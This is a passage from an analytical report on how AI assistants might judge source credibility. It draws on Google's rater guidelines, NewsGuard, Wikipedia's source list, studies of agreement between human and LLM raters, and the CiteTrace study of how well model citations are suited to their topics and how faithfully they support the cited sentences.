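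Google gave a less dramatic explanation, saying that it makes broad changes several times a year, that nothing was wrong with the pages that fell in the rankings, and that other pages had previously received too little credit. It offered no specific fix, but Danny Sullivan, its public liaison for search, advised site owners to read the rater guidelines for a better idea of what the company considers great content.

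The sites' complaint that raters demoted them conflicts with Google's description of the programme, in which no single rating changes a page's ranking. But their broader suspicion that Google was moving its rankings towards the manual's standard is plausible, and Google has never hidden that this is the manual's purpose.

The 2008 study of breast cancer pages found errors far more often on pages that discussed alternative medicine, which gives Google a reason to be careful with such pages that is unrelated to protecting drug companies. The study doesn't show that every page the change pushed down was inaccurate. A change that lowers the ranking of a whole website can also make its sound advice on sleep harder to find because it gives bad advice on cancer.

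The update's procedure did poorly on two of the three marks of fairness. Publishers could read the general rules, which were the same for everyone as far as outsiders can tell. But they couldn't see how the systems had assessed their sites or appeal against the result, and they had no obvious forum for their objections, unlike the European publishers whose complaints about ranking have reached regulators. Detailed explanations would help spammers, which gives Google a reason for secrecy. That reason may satisfy users who already trust Google, but it is unlikely to persuade a publisher who suspects the company of bias.

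### How NewsGuard scores a website

NewsGuard, a company founded in 2018 by the journalist Steven Brill and the former Wall Street Journal publisher Gordon Crovitz, is more open about its decisions. Its staff score news and information websites from 0 to 100 and publish a written explanation for each score. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
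|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge and any conflicts of interest | 5 |
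| Names content creators and gives contact or biographical details | 5 |

NewsGuard gives a site all the points for a criterion or none. It admits that this makes some scores less precise, but considers partial credit unworkable for people rating thousands of sites. It asks publishers for comment before it publishes a failing mark. Satire sites and platforms for user-generated content get a description instead of a score, which would prevent a satirical article from outranking a news report.

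A drawback of adding up points is that a site can make up for failing one criterion by passing others. A site that failed only the first criterion would score 78, which NewsGuard calls "Generally Credible". The company counts that failure as a possible reason to fail the second criterion too, but a site that failed both would still score 60 and be labeled "Credible with Exceptions". Google's manual avoids this problem because good disclosure can't make up for a lack of Trust under its rules. A developer who used NewsGuard's scores as evidence of accuracy should look at the first two criteria separately.

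On 12 May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, now displays the scores next to sources cited by ChatGPT and Gemini. In the company's example, ChatGPT cites the Russian state news agency TASS in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings, and the extension shows TASS's score of 15 with a warning to "proceed with maximum caution". The score appears after the assistant has written its answer, so it doesn't affect which sources the assistant chooses.

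According to NewsGuard, the leading chatbots repeated false claims 28.79% of the time when it tested them on controversial news topics. The company sells a product that addresses this problem. The figure describes prompts about known false claims, so it shouldn't be read as an error rate for ordinary questions. Each subscriber chooses to see NewsGuard's scores, so people who distrust the company can do without them. They wouldn't have that choice if a developer built the scores into the assistant for everyone.

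### The charge of political bias

The website of Newsmax, a television network friendly to President Trump, has a score of 20, which is too low to include the points for either of the first two criteria. A Newsmax spokesperson said Brill started NewsGuard to deprive conservative media of advertising, and described him as a longtime Democratic activist and donor, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026). Brill replied that he has never donated to a politician and that his only political work was for a Republican mayor of New York when he was a student. The conservative Media Research Center has published studies contending that NewsGuard tends to rate liberal outlets higher.

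In a petition to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), NewsGuard (2026) answered with counterexamples. Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, the Washington Examiner higher than the Daily Beast, and the Daily Caller higher than the Daily Kos.

Neither kind of evidence settles whether NewsGuard's ratings are biased. NewsGuard picked the three favourable pairs, and its ratings of thousands of other sites could still be biased. A difference in average scores doesn't prove bias either, because one group of outlets may publish false claims more often than the other. A better test would have reviewers with different political views apply the first two criteria to random articles with the outlet's name removed. Average differences in language models' ratings of news outlets are hard to interpret for the same reason.

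Even a perfectly consistent reviewer has to decide which false claims are significant enough to fail a site. NewsGuard uses its own judgment, and people who care about different issues could reasonably decide differently.

### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

In May 2025 the FTC ordered NewsGuard to hand over records going back to its founding in 2018. NewsGuard called this retaliation for its ratings of conservative outlets and sued in February 2026, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. NewsGuard pointed to a November 2024 post in which Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, accused it of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media.

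Ferguson gives the FTC's side in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. The agency was investigating whether advertisers and agencies had illegally agreed to withhold advertising by using shared lists of unsuitable publishers. The order to NewsGuard was one of 17 still outstanding, and other recipients had not published ratings like NewsGuard's. FTC staff had met NewsGuard's representatives at least ten times and narrowed the demands. Ferguson describes his earlier statements as an official's ordinary remarks about enforcement priorities.

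The antitrust concern is legitimate in principle. One advertiser may avoid any website it likes, but competitors who agree to avoid the same websites could be breaking the law even if the ratings they use are accurate. But the FTC's remedy is broad. To approve the merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic, it barred the new company from using services that rate news sites. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports that a later settlement with Dentsu, WPP and Publicis stops them from directing advertisers' money according to "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless an advertiser explicitly asks. Agencies therefore can't use ratings by default, though an individual advertiser may still choose to.

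The FTC withdrew its demand for records in April 2026, saying that the settlement had resolved the issue. Soon afterwards Judge Dabney Friedrich denied NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because the company had not shown irreparable harm, but she left it free to ask again. *A First Amendment Win*, a defence of NewsGuard by the R Street Institute, a think tank, welcomes the withdrawal but objects that the restrictions on the advertising companies remain. It also cites a similar case in which a court found that the FTC had retaliated against Media Matters, a liberal group.

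NewsGuard appealed, and its lawyer argued the case before federal appeals judges on 6 October 2026, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges questioned him about what harm the company had suffered. They appear not to have ruled as of early December, so the latest ruling is Friedrich's order, which doesn't decide whether the ratings are biased or whether the FTC retaliated.

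The dispute shows developers that publishing criteria doesn't make people accept them. NewsGuard explains its scores and lets publishers respond, yet some of the publishers it rates badly still regard it as a political opponent. Part of the reason is that a low score, which does little harm if only a few subscribers see it, could do a great deal if large advertisers or popular assistants act on it. Publishers then have more reason to ask who gave the rater that power.

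### Wikipedia's list of discussed sources

Wikipedia's editors use a different procedure for the same problem. They keep a public list of sources whose reliability they have discussed repeatedly. Its categories include generally reliable, generally unreliable, deprecated (editors should normally avoid the source), and one for sources that need extra care or on which editors have reached no consensus. Each entry links to the archived arguments, and anyone can start a new discussion if circumstances change. The editor who closes a formal discussion is supposed to judge the arguments by Wikipedia's policies, not just count votes.

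The list rates sources by whether they can support a statement in an encyclopedia, which is close to what an assistant needs to know. A source can have separate entries for different topics, as Fox News does for politics and science and for its other coverage. A source may be missing from the list only because nobody has argued about it, so its absence doesn't indicate whether it is reliable.

Open argument doesn't guarantee a fair result. The participants are volunteers and don't necessarily represent readers. Larry Sanger, who helped found Wikipedia and later became one of its critics, has called for an end to its source blacklists because he thinks they exclude conservative and religious views. Defenders can reply that critics may join the discussion and bring evidence, but a newcomer who doesn't know the policies, or whose side has few active editors, may struggle to influence the result.

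| | Google's raters | NewsGuard | Wikipedia's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Paid raters, by Google's rules | The company's journalists | Volunteer editors |
| Are the reasons public? | No, only the rules | Yes, for each score | Yes, in archived discussions |
| Can a publisher object? | Not to a rating | Yes, before a failing mark appears | Yes, by joining or starting a discussion |

The three aren't fully independent, which could limit the legitimacy a developer might gain by combining them. Google's raters use Wikipedia to research reputations, so a negative view among Wikipedia's editors could count twice.

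A safer way to borrow from Wikipedia would be to copy its procedure. For each source that an assistant restricts, the developer could publish the topic, the evidence and the date of the decision, and let anyone challenge the decision with new evidence. This would probably not persuade someone who sells a lemon cure, but it would give someone like the aerosol scientist of April 2020 somewhere to send their evidence.

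## Agreement among human raters and language models

Premise 2 of the case for borrowing the manual is that two careful people, or a person and a model, will give the same page roughly the same score. This matters because a publisher who challenges a decision about a source can reasonably ask whether another rater would have made the same one. Google does not appear to publish how often its raters agree on Page Quality, so most of the evidence comes from similar tasks.

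### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters sort the same 100 pages into trustworthy and untrustworthy ones:

| | Rater B: trustworthy | Rater B: untrustworthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: trustworthy | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Rater A: untrustworthy | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 84 pages, which sounds good. But both raters call 80% of the pages trustworthy, so they would often agree even if they handed out their labels at random. The chance of a match would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters fill:

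κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually call 0.5 moderate. If a kappa of 0.5 is measured on only 100 pages, the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.28 and 0.72. With 400 pages, the range narrows to about 0.39 to 0.61.

Unweighted kappa treats all disagreements equally, which suits a yes-or-no label but not Google's nine-step slider. If one rater chose Medium and another chose Medium+, it would count that as just as large a disagreement as Lowest and Highest. Weighted kappa penalizes larger gaps more heavily.

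Kappa can also be near zero despite high agreement when nearly every page gets the same label. If two raters each reject one page in 100, but not the same one, they agree on 98 pages and their kappa is −0.01. *ragR* (2026), which describes software for checking AI answers against retrieved documents, reports one experiment in which the software and human annotators agreed 98.7% of the time, with a kappa of −0.010. In *SciToT* (2026), people gave the top relevance score 92.5% of the time, yet their agreement beyond chance was limited. A developer who tests the rater guidelines on ordinary, mostly acceptable pages could get the same result, so the sample needs many bad pages.

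Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. In the table above, at least one rater is wrong about each of the 16 disputed pages, so the two average at least eight mistakes per 100 pages, and both could be wrong about any of the other 84. Two raters who trust every page with a named author and a list of references would agree almost perfectly, although the 2008 study of breast cancer pages found that such features reveal very little about errors.

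### Rating against the clock

Google's manual requires raters to research important claims "to the extent the task time allows", so raters who understand the definitions in the same way can still disagree. The fact-checkers in Wineburg and McGrew's study took more than three minutes on average to find the public relations firm behind minimumwage.com. A rater with that much time would probably rate the site Lowest for hiding its purpose, while a rater who ran out of time might choose Medium.

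Google may ask raters for further explanation when they return tasks, depending on the number and type of tasks returned. A rater who lacks the expertise for a task but wants to avoid these questions has a reason to guess rather than return it.

Researchers who study this workforce have mostly focused on power and labour. *Search algorithms, hidden labour and information control* (Bilić, 2016) examines how Google uses third parties to test its search engine in local markets with different cultures and languages. In a summary of the paper, Bilić connects this hidden labour to the question of whether search is neutral. *A Critique of the Political Economy of Algorithms*, a later study of company filings and rater guidelines, argues that flexible use of labour is one of the foundations of Google's growth.

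Meisner, Duffy and Ziewitz (2022), in *The labor of search engine evaluation*, describe raters as contingent workers who supply a "human check" on search algorithms. In their subtitle, they ask whether the work makes algorithms more human or humans more algorithmic. This matters for kappa because a company can raise agreement by making its rules more mechanical. If Google told raters to give Lowest to every page without a named author, they would agree nearly all the time, but a simple program could assign the same ratings.

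Some raters who work on Gemini and AI Overviews for GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, also described strong time pressure in interviews with The Guardian in September 2025. One worker's time limit had fallen from 30 minutes per task to 15, in which she had to read, check and rate about 500 words per response. Google replied that raters' feedback is one of many data points it combines and doesn't directly affect its algorithms or models. The same month, Wired reported that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 contractors during a dispute over pay and conditions. Internal documents suggested that the company was using raters' work to train an AI system that could replace them.

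These accounts suggest that a developer who wants careful ratings should publish the time limit with the instructions. They are about AI answers, so they don't show how long a rater gets for a web page.

### Rating for a locale

Google requires raters to represent the people of their locale, so raters in different locales can correctly give different scores. An English page about Barack Obama is very helpful in Singapore, where English is the dominant language. An English page about a Samsung tablet is much less useful in Korea, because few people there could read it. It therefore makes sense to calculate agreement separately for each locale.

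Within a locale, the rule should help raters with different politics agree, since they are all trying to predict how the same public will react. But they have no survey of that public to consult, so raters may assume that their neighbours think as they do. A group of raters with similar backgrounds could then agree closely while misjudging everyone else.

The rule makes more sense for usefulness and offence than for facts. Whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets doesn't depend on how many people in a country believe it is. An assistant should therefore adapt to the user's language, laws and health system, but it has no reason to change its standard of medical evidence from one country to another.

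### Lay people and experts

Even trained people often disagree about documents. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, collected several earlier measurements:

| What people judged | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Whether a web page is spam | 0.56 |
| Whether a news item is positive or negative | 0.44 |
| Relevance of medical articles | 0.41 |
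| Relevance, two groups of trained assessors | 0.52 |
| Relevance, crowd workers against the original assessors | 0.24 to 0.52 |
| Relevance, workers in a controlled laboratory against the original assessors | 0.58 |

The spam figure is for the task most similar to Google's screening for Lowest pages. Individual raters are also inconsistent. In another study that Thomas and colleagues cite, assessors who saw a document a second time repeated their first label only 52% of the time.

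Average ratings are much more reliable than individual ones. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, asked nearly 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sources. With Democrats and Republicans weighted equally, the average ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. Leaving out people unfamiliar with a source made the crowd much less effective, perhaps because not having heard of a news website is a reason to doubt it.

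The correlation is impressive, but the sources fell into three very different groups: mainstream outlets, extremely partisan websites and publishers of invented stories. It is easier to rank a national newspaper above a hoax site than to rank two newspapers. Individual articles are also harder to rate. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, and their ratings correlated with one another at only 0.62 on average. Small, politically balanced groups of lay people, who saw just the headline and first sentence or so, matched the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers matched each other.

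Simple arithmetic explains how a good crowd can consist of unreliable people. If the scores of single raters have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, the average of 10 raters should have a correlation of about

(10 × 0.3) ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 0.81

with the average of 10 similar raters. An assistant could benefit from this if its developer had many people rate each frequently cited website in advance.

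### Microsoft's test of relevance labels

Language models can rate far more pages than people can, and most tests of them as raters concern relevance. Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft took 3,000 query-document pairs from a 2004 test collection, for which trained assessors had written the search topics and labelled the documents. The researchers asked a version of GPT-4 to label the same pairs, using 32 prompts with different combinations of five optional features.

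The model's agreement with the assessors ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.64, depending on the prompt. When the researchers reworded the best prompt in 42 ways intended to keep its meaning, kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. They couldn't tell from the wording which versions would do well. A claim that the model agrees with people is therefore incomplete without the exact prompt.

Two of the five features are especially relevant to anyone who wants to use Google's manual. Telling the model that it was a search quality rater, partly as shorthand for Google's guidelines, lowered kappa by 0.04 on average, so mentioning the job title is no substitute for supplying the rules. Asking for separate topicality and trustworthiness scores before the overall score raised kappa by 0.21.

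That increase doesn't show that GPT-4 could judge trust, because the prompt left trustworthiness undefined and the researchers compared only the overall score with the assessors' relevance labels. They suspect that working in steps helped the model more than the choice of aspects did.

Microsoft had used models for most of Bing's offline measurements since late 2022, together with expert human labellers. It compared labels with the preferences of people who had marked results of their own searches as good, neutral or bad. The model was 28% more accurate than typical crowd workers at a twentieth of the cost. Microsoft's employees were 24% more accurate than the crowd but cost eight times as much. Trained assessors redid a sample of the model's labels every week to detect any change.

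Thomas and colleagues cautioned that, even with these labels, Bing still needed other systems to counter spam and misinformation, as well as editorial input on topics such as health and finance. A standard of credible evidence matters most on those topics.

### Who should write the answer key

Ian Soboroff works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the yearly TREC comparisons of search systems. In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), he argues that judging a document's relevance and retrieving relevant documents are the same problem, so if a model were a good judge of relevance, people would use it as the search engine.

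His main argument then has three steps:

1. An evaluation compares a system's choices with an answer key, so a system that matches the key gets a perfect score.
2. A system that is better than the key must sometimes make a different choice, which the evaluation counts as an error.
3. If a model writes the key, the evaluation therefore can't recognise any system that is better than that model.

For example, a developer might use last year's model to grade the sources that this year's assistant chooses. Suppose the assistant discovers that an attractive medical website belongs to a supplement company, and avoids it. If the older model missed the connection, it would mark the assistant down for a good decision.

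Soboroff admits that the same limit applies to people, since an assessor makes mistakes and another assessor would make different choices. He still prefers human judgments because search systems exist to help people. He also allows a model to write the answer key if it has more information than the systems it grades, such as human labels for the same questions. A developer could follow this advice by giving the grading model reputation reports that the assistant does not receive.

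Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, tested whether language models can replace human raters, using data from the 2024 TREC comparison. Organisers had scored 75 systems with human labels and with UMBRELA, an open tool that reproduces Microsoft's approach. Clarke and Dietz compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. Tau was 0.89 for all the systems but only 0.56 for the best 15, which means that the rankings disagreed on the order of roughly a fifth of the pairs among those 15. A model could separate good systems from bad ones but was much less useful for choosing among the best.

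One team deliberately tried to exploit the automatic scoring by having a language model choose and order its results. Its system ranked fifth by UMBRELA's labels but 28th by human labels. Clarke and Dietz also simulated every system using UMBRELA to reorder its results before UMBRELA graded them. Twelve systems then scored above 0.95 out of 1 on the automatic measure, but between 0.68 and 0.72 using human labels. Among the top five, systems that ranked higher on the automatic measure tended to rank lower by human labels.

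The reordering also improved the systems by human standards, so the model's judgments were still useful, though they no longer worked as a measurement. The human comparison used only 27 queries, so the exact order of the top systems is uncertain.

Clarke and Dietz argue that only people can provide a gold standard, because only people can determine whether information is useful to them. This is convincing for relevance, since the searcher's needs partly define the right answer, but less convincing for credibility. A page that gives the wrong dose is wrong even if every rater, human or model, approves it. For informational pages, developers should therefore check both kinds of rater against facts that specialists have established.

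### Newer models and the habit of saying yes

Newer models agree more closely with people on simple relevance labels. In *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) repeated Microsoft's test with models that anyone can download. All but two matched or beat the original kappa of 0.64, and the best reached 0.80. Agreement is still lower on finer distinctions. With four grades of relevance instead of two, one of the stronger models had a kappa of about 0.4 on web queries.

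The models also rated too many documents as relevant. When given only the query, they called 71% of the documents in a 2019 test set relevant, compared with 44% for human assessors. Keller and colleagues then had a model write out what the searcher wanted and which documents should count. This lowered the share to 60% and made the models agree more with each other. A short instruction to "prefer credible sources" would probably leave a model similarly free to decide what counts as credible, which is a reason to include the manual's definitions and examples.

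In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in four small models, which graded between 45% and 67% of passages higher than people had. The models were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so a developer couldn't find the errors by looking for low-confidence answers. Shortening a passage tended to lower its grade even when its meaning stayed the same.

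When the models compared two passages, they changed their choice in 24% to 45% of comparisons after the researchers swapped the order of the passages. When a model chose the same passage in both orders, it was right in 85% to 93% of cases. An assistant choosing between two pages could compare them in both orders and treat conflicting choices as a tie. The models tested are far weaker than the best ones available at the end of 2026, so these results may overstate the error rates of newer models, but the test is easy to repeat.

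Language models and human raters still often disagree on difficult questions. In the 2025 TREC comparison, which used long requests of several sentences, the best automatic judges matched human assessors on only 30% to 34% of labels, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026). Yet models can disagree with people about single documents and still rank search systems in a similar order, as *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. Labels from models are therefore safer for comparing search systems than for choosing the sources of a single answer.

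### Models as judges of credibility

A model can be excellent at judging relevance but poor at judging credibility. The herbal company's blog should get a relevance label of "yes", but to judge its credibility, the model needs information about who runs it.

People, too, seem to find these more complicated judgments difficult. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers assessed how well AI assistants' responses support users' control over their own decisions. A single worker's scores agreed weakly with the average of the others (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). OpenAI's o3 model agreed better with the workers' average, at 0.58. When the researchers reviewed disagreements between o3 and the workers, they tended to side with o3, and suggested that the workers may have lacked knowledge or time. If so, a model that disagrees with lay raters isn't necessarily wrong.

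*Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) is closer to the subject of credibility, because it describes an automatic judge for systems that help readers decide whether to trust a news article. The judge agreed with human assessors on 86.7% of labels for answers, but kappa was only 0.50, almost the same combination as in the worked example. The labels rate how well a system helps the reader and don't rate the news outlets themselves.

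*Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models* (Yang and Menczer, 2025) compared nine models' ratings of news websites with those of human experts. The models agreed strongly with each other, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, but only moderately with the experts, at 0.50. If the experts are right, the models were less accurate than their agreement with each other would suggest. Models that learned from much of the same text may share the same mistaken impressions, so checking one model's rating against another's is less helpful than it seems.

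Larger models more often declined to rate a website because they lacked information, while smaller ones made more errors. For an obscure local website, declining is better because it gives the assistant a reason to research the publisher.

Yang and Menczer also found a liberal bias in the default ratings of all the models, which is as hard to interpret as the average differences in NewsGuard's scores. The effect of assigning a political role is clearer. When they told a model to act as a partisan, its ratings shifted in favour of outlets on that side. The outlets' records hadn't changed, so the shift must have come from the prompt. An assistant that adapts to a user's political views could make the same mistake and apply different standards of evidence for users on opposite sides.

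A developer could test for this by asking a model to rate the same outlets under neutral, left-wing and right-wing descriptions of the user, and requiring the scores to stay the same. Testing premise 2 itself would require people and a model to apply Google's full procedure to the same few hundred pages, with equal time and access to a search engine. Specialists could then check the factual claims on those pages to show whether the raters agreed because the pages were accurate or because they all relied on the same signs of credibility.

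## Page quality and support for a particular claim

Premise 4 of the case for borrowing the manual could still fail even if raters and models agreed perfectly about a page, because the page's score has to apply to the specific sentence that cites it. A citation has to pass three tests: the page must be good (page quality), its kind of source must suit the topic (source suitability), and the page must support the sentence (citation fidelity).

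Google's manual covers page quality in detail, and its stricter rules for high-stakes topics cover part of source suitability. It has no rule for citation fidelity, because raters score pages without seeing the claims that cite them.

### Three citations for one sentence

Suppose the person who asked about sleep medicines in pregnancy gets the answer that a particular tablet is "safe throughout pregnancy". Each of these invented citations for that sentence passes two tests and fails the other:

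| Cited page | Good page? | Suitable source? | Supports the sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A health agency's current page, which advises against the tablet in the last three months | Yes | Yes | No |
| The manufacturer's clear and honest product page, which describes the tablet as safe throughout pregnancy | Yes | No, the company sells the tablet | Yes |
| A health agency's page from 20 years ago, with advice that doctors have since abandoned | No | Yes | Yes |

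A page standard can't detect the mistake in the top row. The agency's page deserves its Highest rating, and the agency's name makes the false sentence more convincing than it would be without a link. An assistant that averaged the results of the three tests would give all these citations the same fairly good score, so a developer should require a citation to pass every test.

### How CiteTrace scores a citation

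Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, measured suitability and fidelity together. They used 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. The communities cover subjects such as medicine, law, cooking and programming, which require expertise and where companies have a reason to influence the answers. Between 26 March and 9 April 2026, the researchers put every question to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They instructed the models to search the web and answer accurately, without expressing a preference for any kind of source.

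The models produced 112,000 answers with about 1.27 million citations. The researchers could download the cited page for 63% of these. After removing defective citations, they had 761,495 left, which make up the dataset they named CiteTrace. Each entry links a question, a short passage of the answer and the text of the cited page.

A small language model, GPT-4o mini, labelled the topic of each page and the type of source. A 10-by-6 matrix then converted the two labels into a suitability score from 1 to 5, where 1 and 2 count as failures. Four of its ten rows show the idea:

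| Topic of the page | Official institution | Research paper | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Programming and data | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Seo and colleagues based the matrix on Google's YMYL category and on the CRAAP test (currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose), a checklist that the librarian Sarah Blakeslee published in 2004. Under each heading, readers ask questions such as when the page was last updated or whether its author wants to sell something. For each topic, a panel of ten people, most of them specialists, also rated the combinations in the matrix. Every score was less than two points from the panel's consensus.

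### When the type of source stands for credibility

The matrix leaves out most of the CRAAP test. A reader applying the test examines a particular page, but the matrix uses only the page's topic and the type of source, so relying on it means assuming that the type is a good enough guide to credibility.

This assumption fails in some of the cases that make reputation research worthwhile. CiteTrace counts professional associations as official institutions, so the American College of Pediatricians, the splinter group that fooled most of the Stanford students, would probably get the same score of 5 as the American Academy of Pediatrics. The aerosol scientist's blog of April 2020 would get a 1, as would a blog that sells herbal remedies. The panels' ratings support the general view that blogs are poor medical sources, but don't show how often a particular blog is an exception.

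An alternative is to rate each publisher. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) does this for cited news websites, using scores from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades outlets on their factual reporting. These scores can distinguish a careful newspaper from a careless one, while CiteTrace gives both a 3 on medical topics. But every article in a newspaper gets the same score, whether it is good or bad.

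The matrix row also depends on the topic of the cited page, not the topic of the question. Suppose an assistant answers the pregnancy question with a lifestyle blog's page about bedtime teas. The page gets a 1 if the judge labels it medical and a 4 if the judge labels it everyday life, though the risk to the person asking is the same. A developer who borrows the matrix could choose the row by the question's topic instead.

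CiteTrace has a separate matrix for whether a page's purpose fits what the user wants. Only 5.1% of citations failed this test. The matrix gives a promotional page the lowest score as a source for a simple fact. This makes sense when the fact is whether a tablet is safe, but it would also penalise citing a local shop's page for the shop's own prices.

### Suitable sources and unsupported sentences

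Overall, 27.1% of the citations failed on suitability and 30.6% failed on fidelity. Seo and colleagues describe the fidelity failures as citations that distort their source. In most of these cases, the judge couldn't find the claim anywhere on the page.

The published overlaps between the failures allow a direct check on premise 4. They imply that about 6.6% of citations failed on both suitability and fidelity, and that only about half passed both tests. About 33% of citations of suitable sources failed on fidelity, compared with about 24% of citations of unsuitable ones. In this sample, a suitable source was somewhat less likely to support the sentence that cited it.

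One reason is that the models that chose the most suitable sources had some of the worst fidelity scores. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 have almost opposite profiles:

| | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Citations that failed on suitability | 8.0% | 30.1% |
| Citations that failed on fidelity | 42.3% | 12.3% |
| Citations of official institutions | 41.8% | 12.8% |
| Citations of blogs and social media | 5.3% | 31.8% |

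For example, when asked about exercising after giving blood, Claude Haiku warned about dizziness and bruising. The warning matches the cited page almost word for word, but the page is from a fitness app's blog.

GPT-5's example is less clear. Someone asked what definition of "significant" would make it true that 99% of people infected with COVID-19 have no significant illness. GPT-5 replied that if only death counts, about 99.4% of infected people survived, and it cited the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The judge labelled this citation fabricated because the figure isn't on the page. But the page supports the figure, because it gives estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which means that 0.63% died and about 99.4% survived.

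A sentence can also be true when the cited page doesn't support it at all. In another of CiteTrace's examples, a model gave correct technical details about an image-recognition program but cited a tutorial that doesn't contain them. The details came from the program's original research paper. The citation should fail because the reader can't use it to check the sentence, but the 30.6% doesn't measure how often answers are wrong.

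The fidelity scale also passes some of the most dangerous mistakes. Its levels are supported (5), amplified (4), contradicted (3), misattributed (2) and fabricated (1), and only the last two count as failures. If an assistant cited the health agency's page for the claim that the tablet is safe throughout pregnancy, the citation would count as contradicted and would pass. If it dropped the words "if your doctor agrees" from the agency's advice, the citation would probably count as amplified and would also pass. Contradicted citations make up 1.1% of the total and amplified ones 7.1%. Counting both as failures would raise the failure rate to 38.8%, and developers should do so, at least on medical questions.

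### Possible bias in the fidelity scores

Some of the difference between GPT-5 and Claude Haiku may come from how Seo and colleagues extracted the cited sentences. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the two sentences before each citation mark. If the citation was meant only for the second sentence, the judge may have penalised the model because the page didn't support the first.

The paper's list of extraction methods gives the "cited_text" field as the citation unit for Claude. According to Claude Platform Docs' *Web search tool*, this field contains up to 150 characters of the cited page. If the researchers scored that text, they compared the page with itself, and Claude's fidelity would look much better than it is. But the paper also describes the cited sentence as part of the model's answer, so it isn't clear that this happened. Comparing the sentences in the public dataset with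 the original answers could show whether it did.

The judge also saw at most the first 50,000 characters of each page, so a claim from further down a long report would look fabricated. This could make a model that cites many official reports appear less accurate than it is. None of these problems affects the suitability scores, so the evidence that GPT-5 chose more official sources is stronger than the evidence that it misrepresented them more often.

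Missing pages affect both measures. Seo and colleagues call their failure rates lower bounds, partly because forums and social media pages were the hardest to download. But they also couldn't read PDF files, which made up 16.8% of GPT-5's citations and often come from official bodies and researchers. Including those files would probably lower the suitability failure rate.

### High-stakes topics and differences between providers

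Citations of pages on medicine, law and finance failed on suitability 38.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% for other topics. Part of this gap comes from the matrix, in which 8 of the 18 combinations for these three topics are failures, compared with only 5 of the 42 for other topics. A page about shopping or everyday life can't fail, regardless of who published it.

If citations on the three high-stakes topics had come from the same mix of source types as the whole dataset, about 57% would have failed. The actual rate was much lower, so the models must have used better types of source for these topics than they did overall, though some citations still didn't meet the matrix's standard.

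According to Seo and colleagues, differences between providers account for 88% of the variance in fidelity between the ten models and 96% of the variance in suitability. Across all citations, however, the model that wrote the answer explains less than 9% of the variation in fidelity scores and about 4% in suitability scores. A provider's name therefore helps predict a model's average scores but gives little information about any single citation.

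The researchers suspect that suitability depends mostly on each provider's search tool. Perplexity's results support this. Its reasoning model failed on fidelity in 18.0% of citations, compared with 34.1% for its standard model, but the reasoning model's sources were no more suitable. But with the same search tool, GPT-5 had an 8.0% failure rate on suitability and GPT-5 mini had 14.3%, so the model seems to matter too. Models from one provider also have similar training, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the search tool from that of the model. Researchers could separate them by giving several models the same search results.

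### How many answers contain a bad citation

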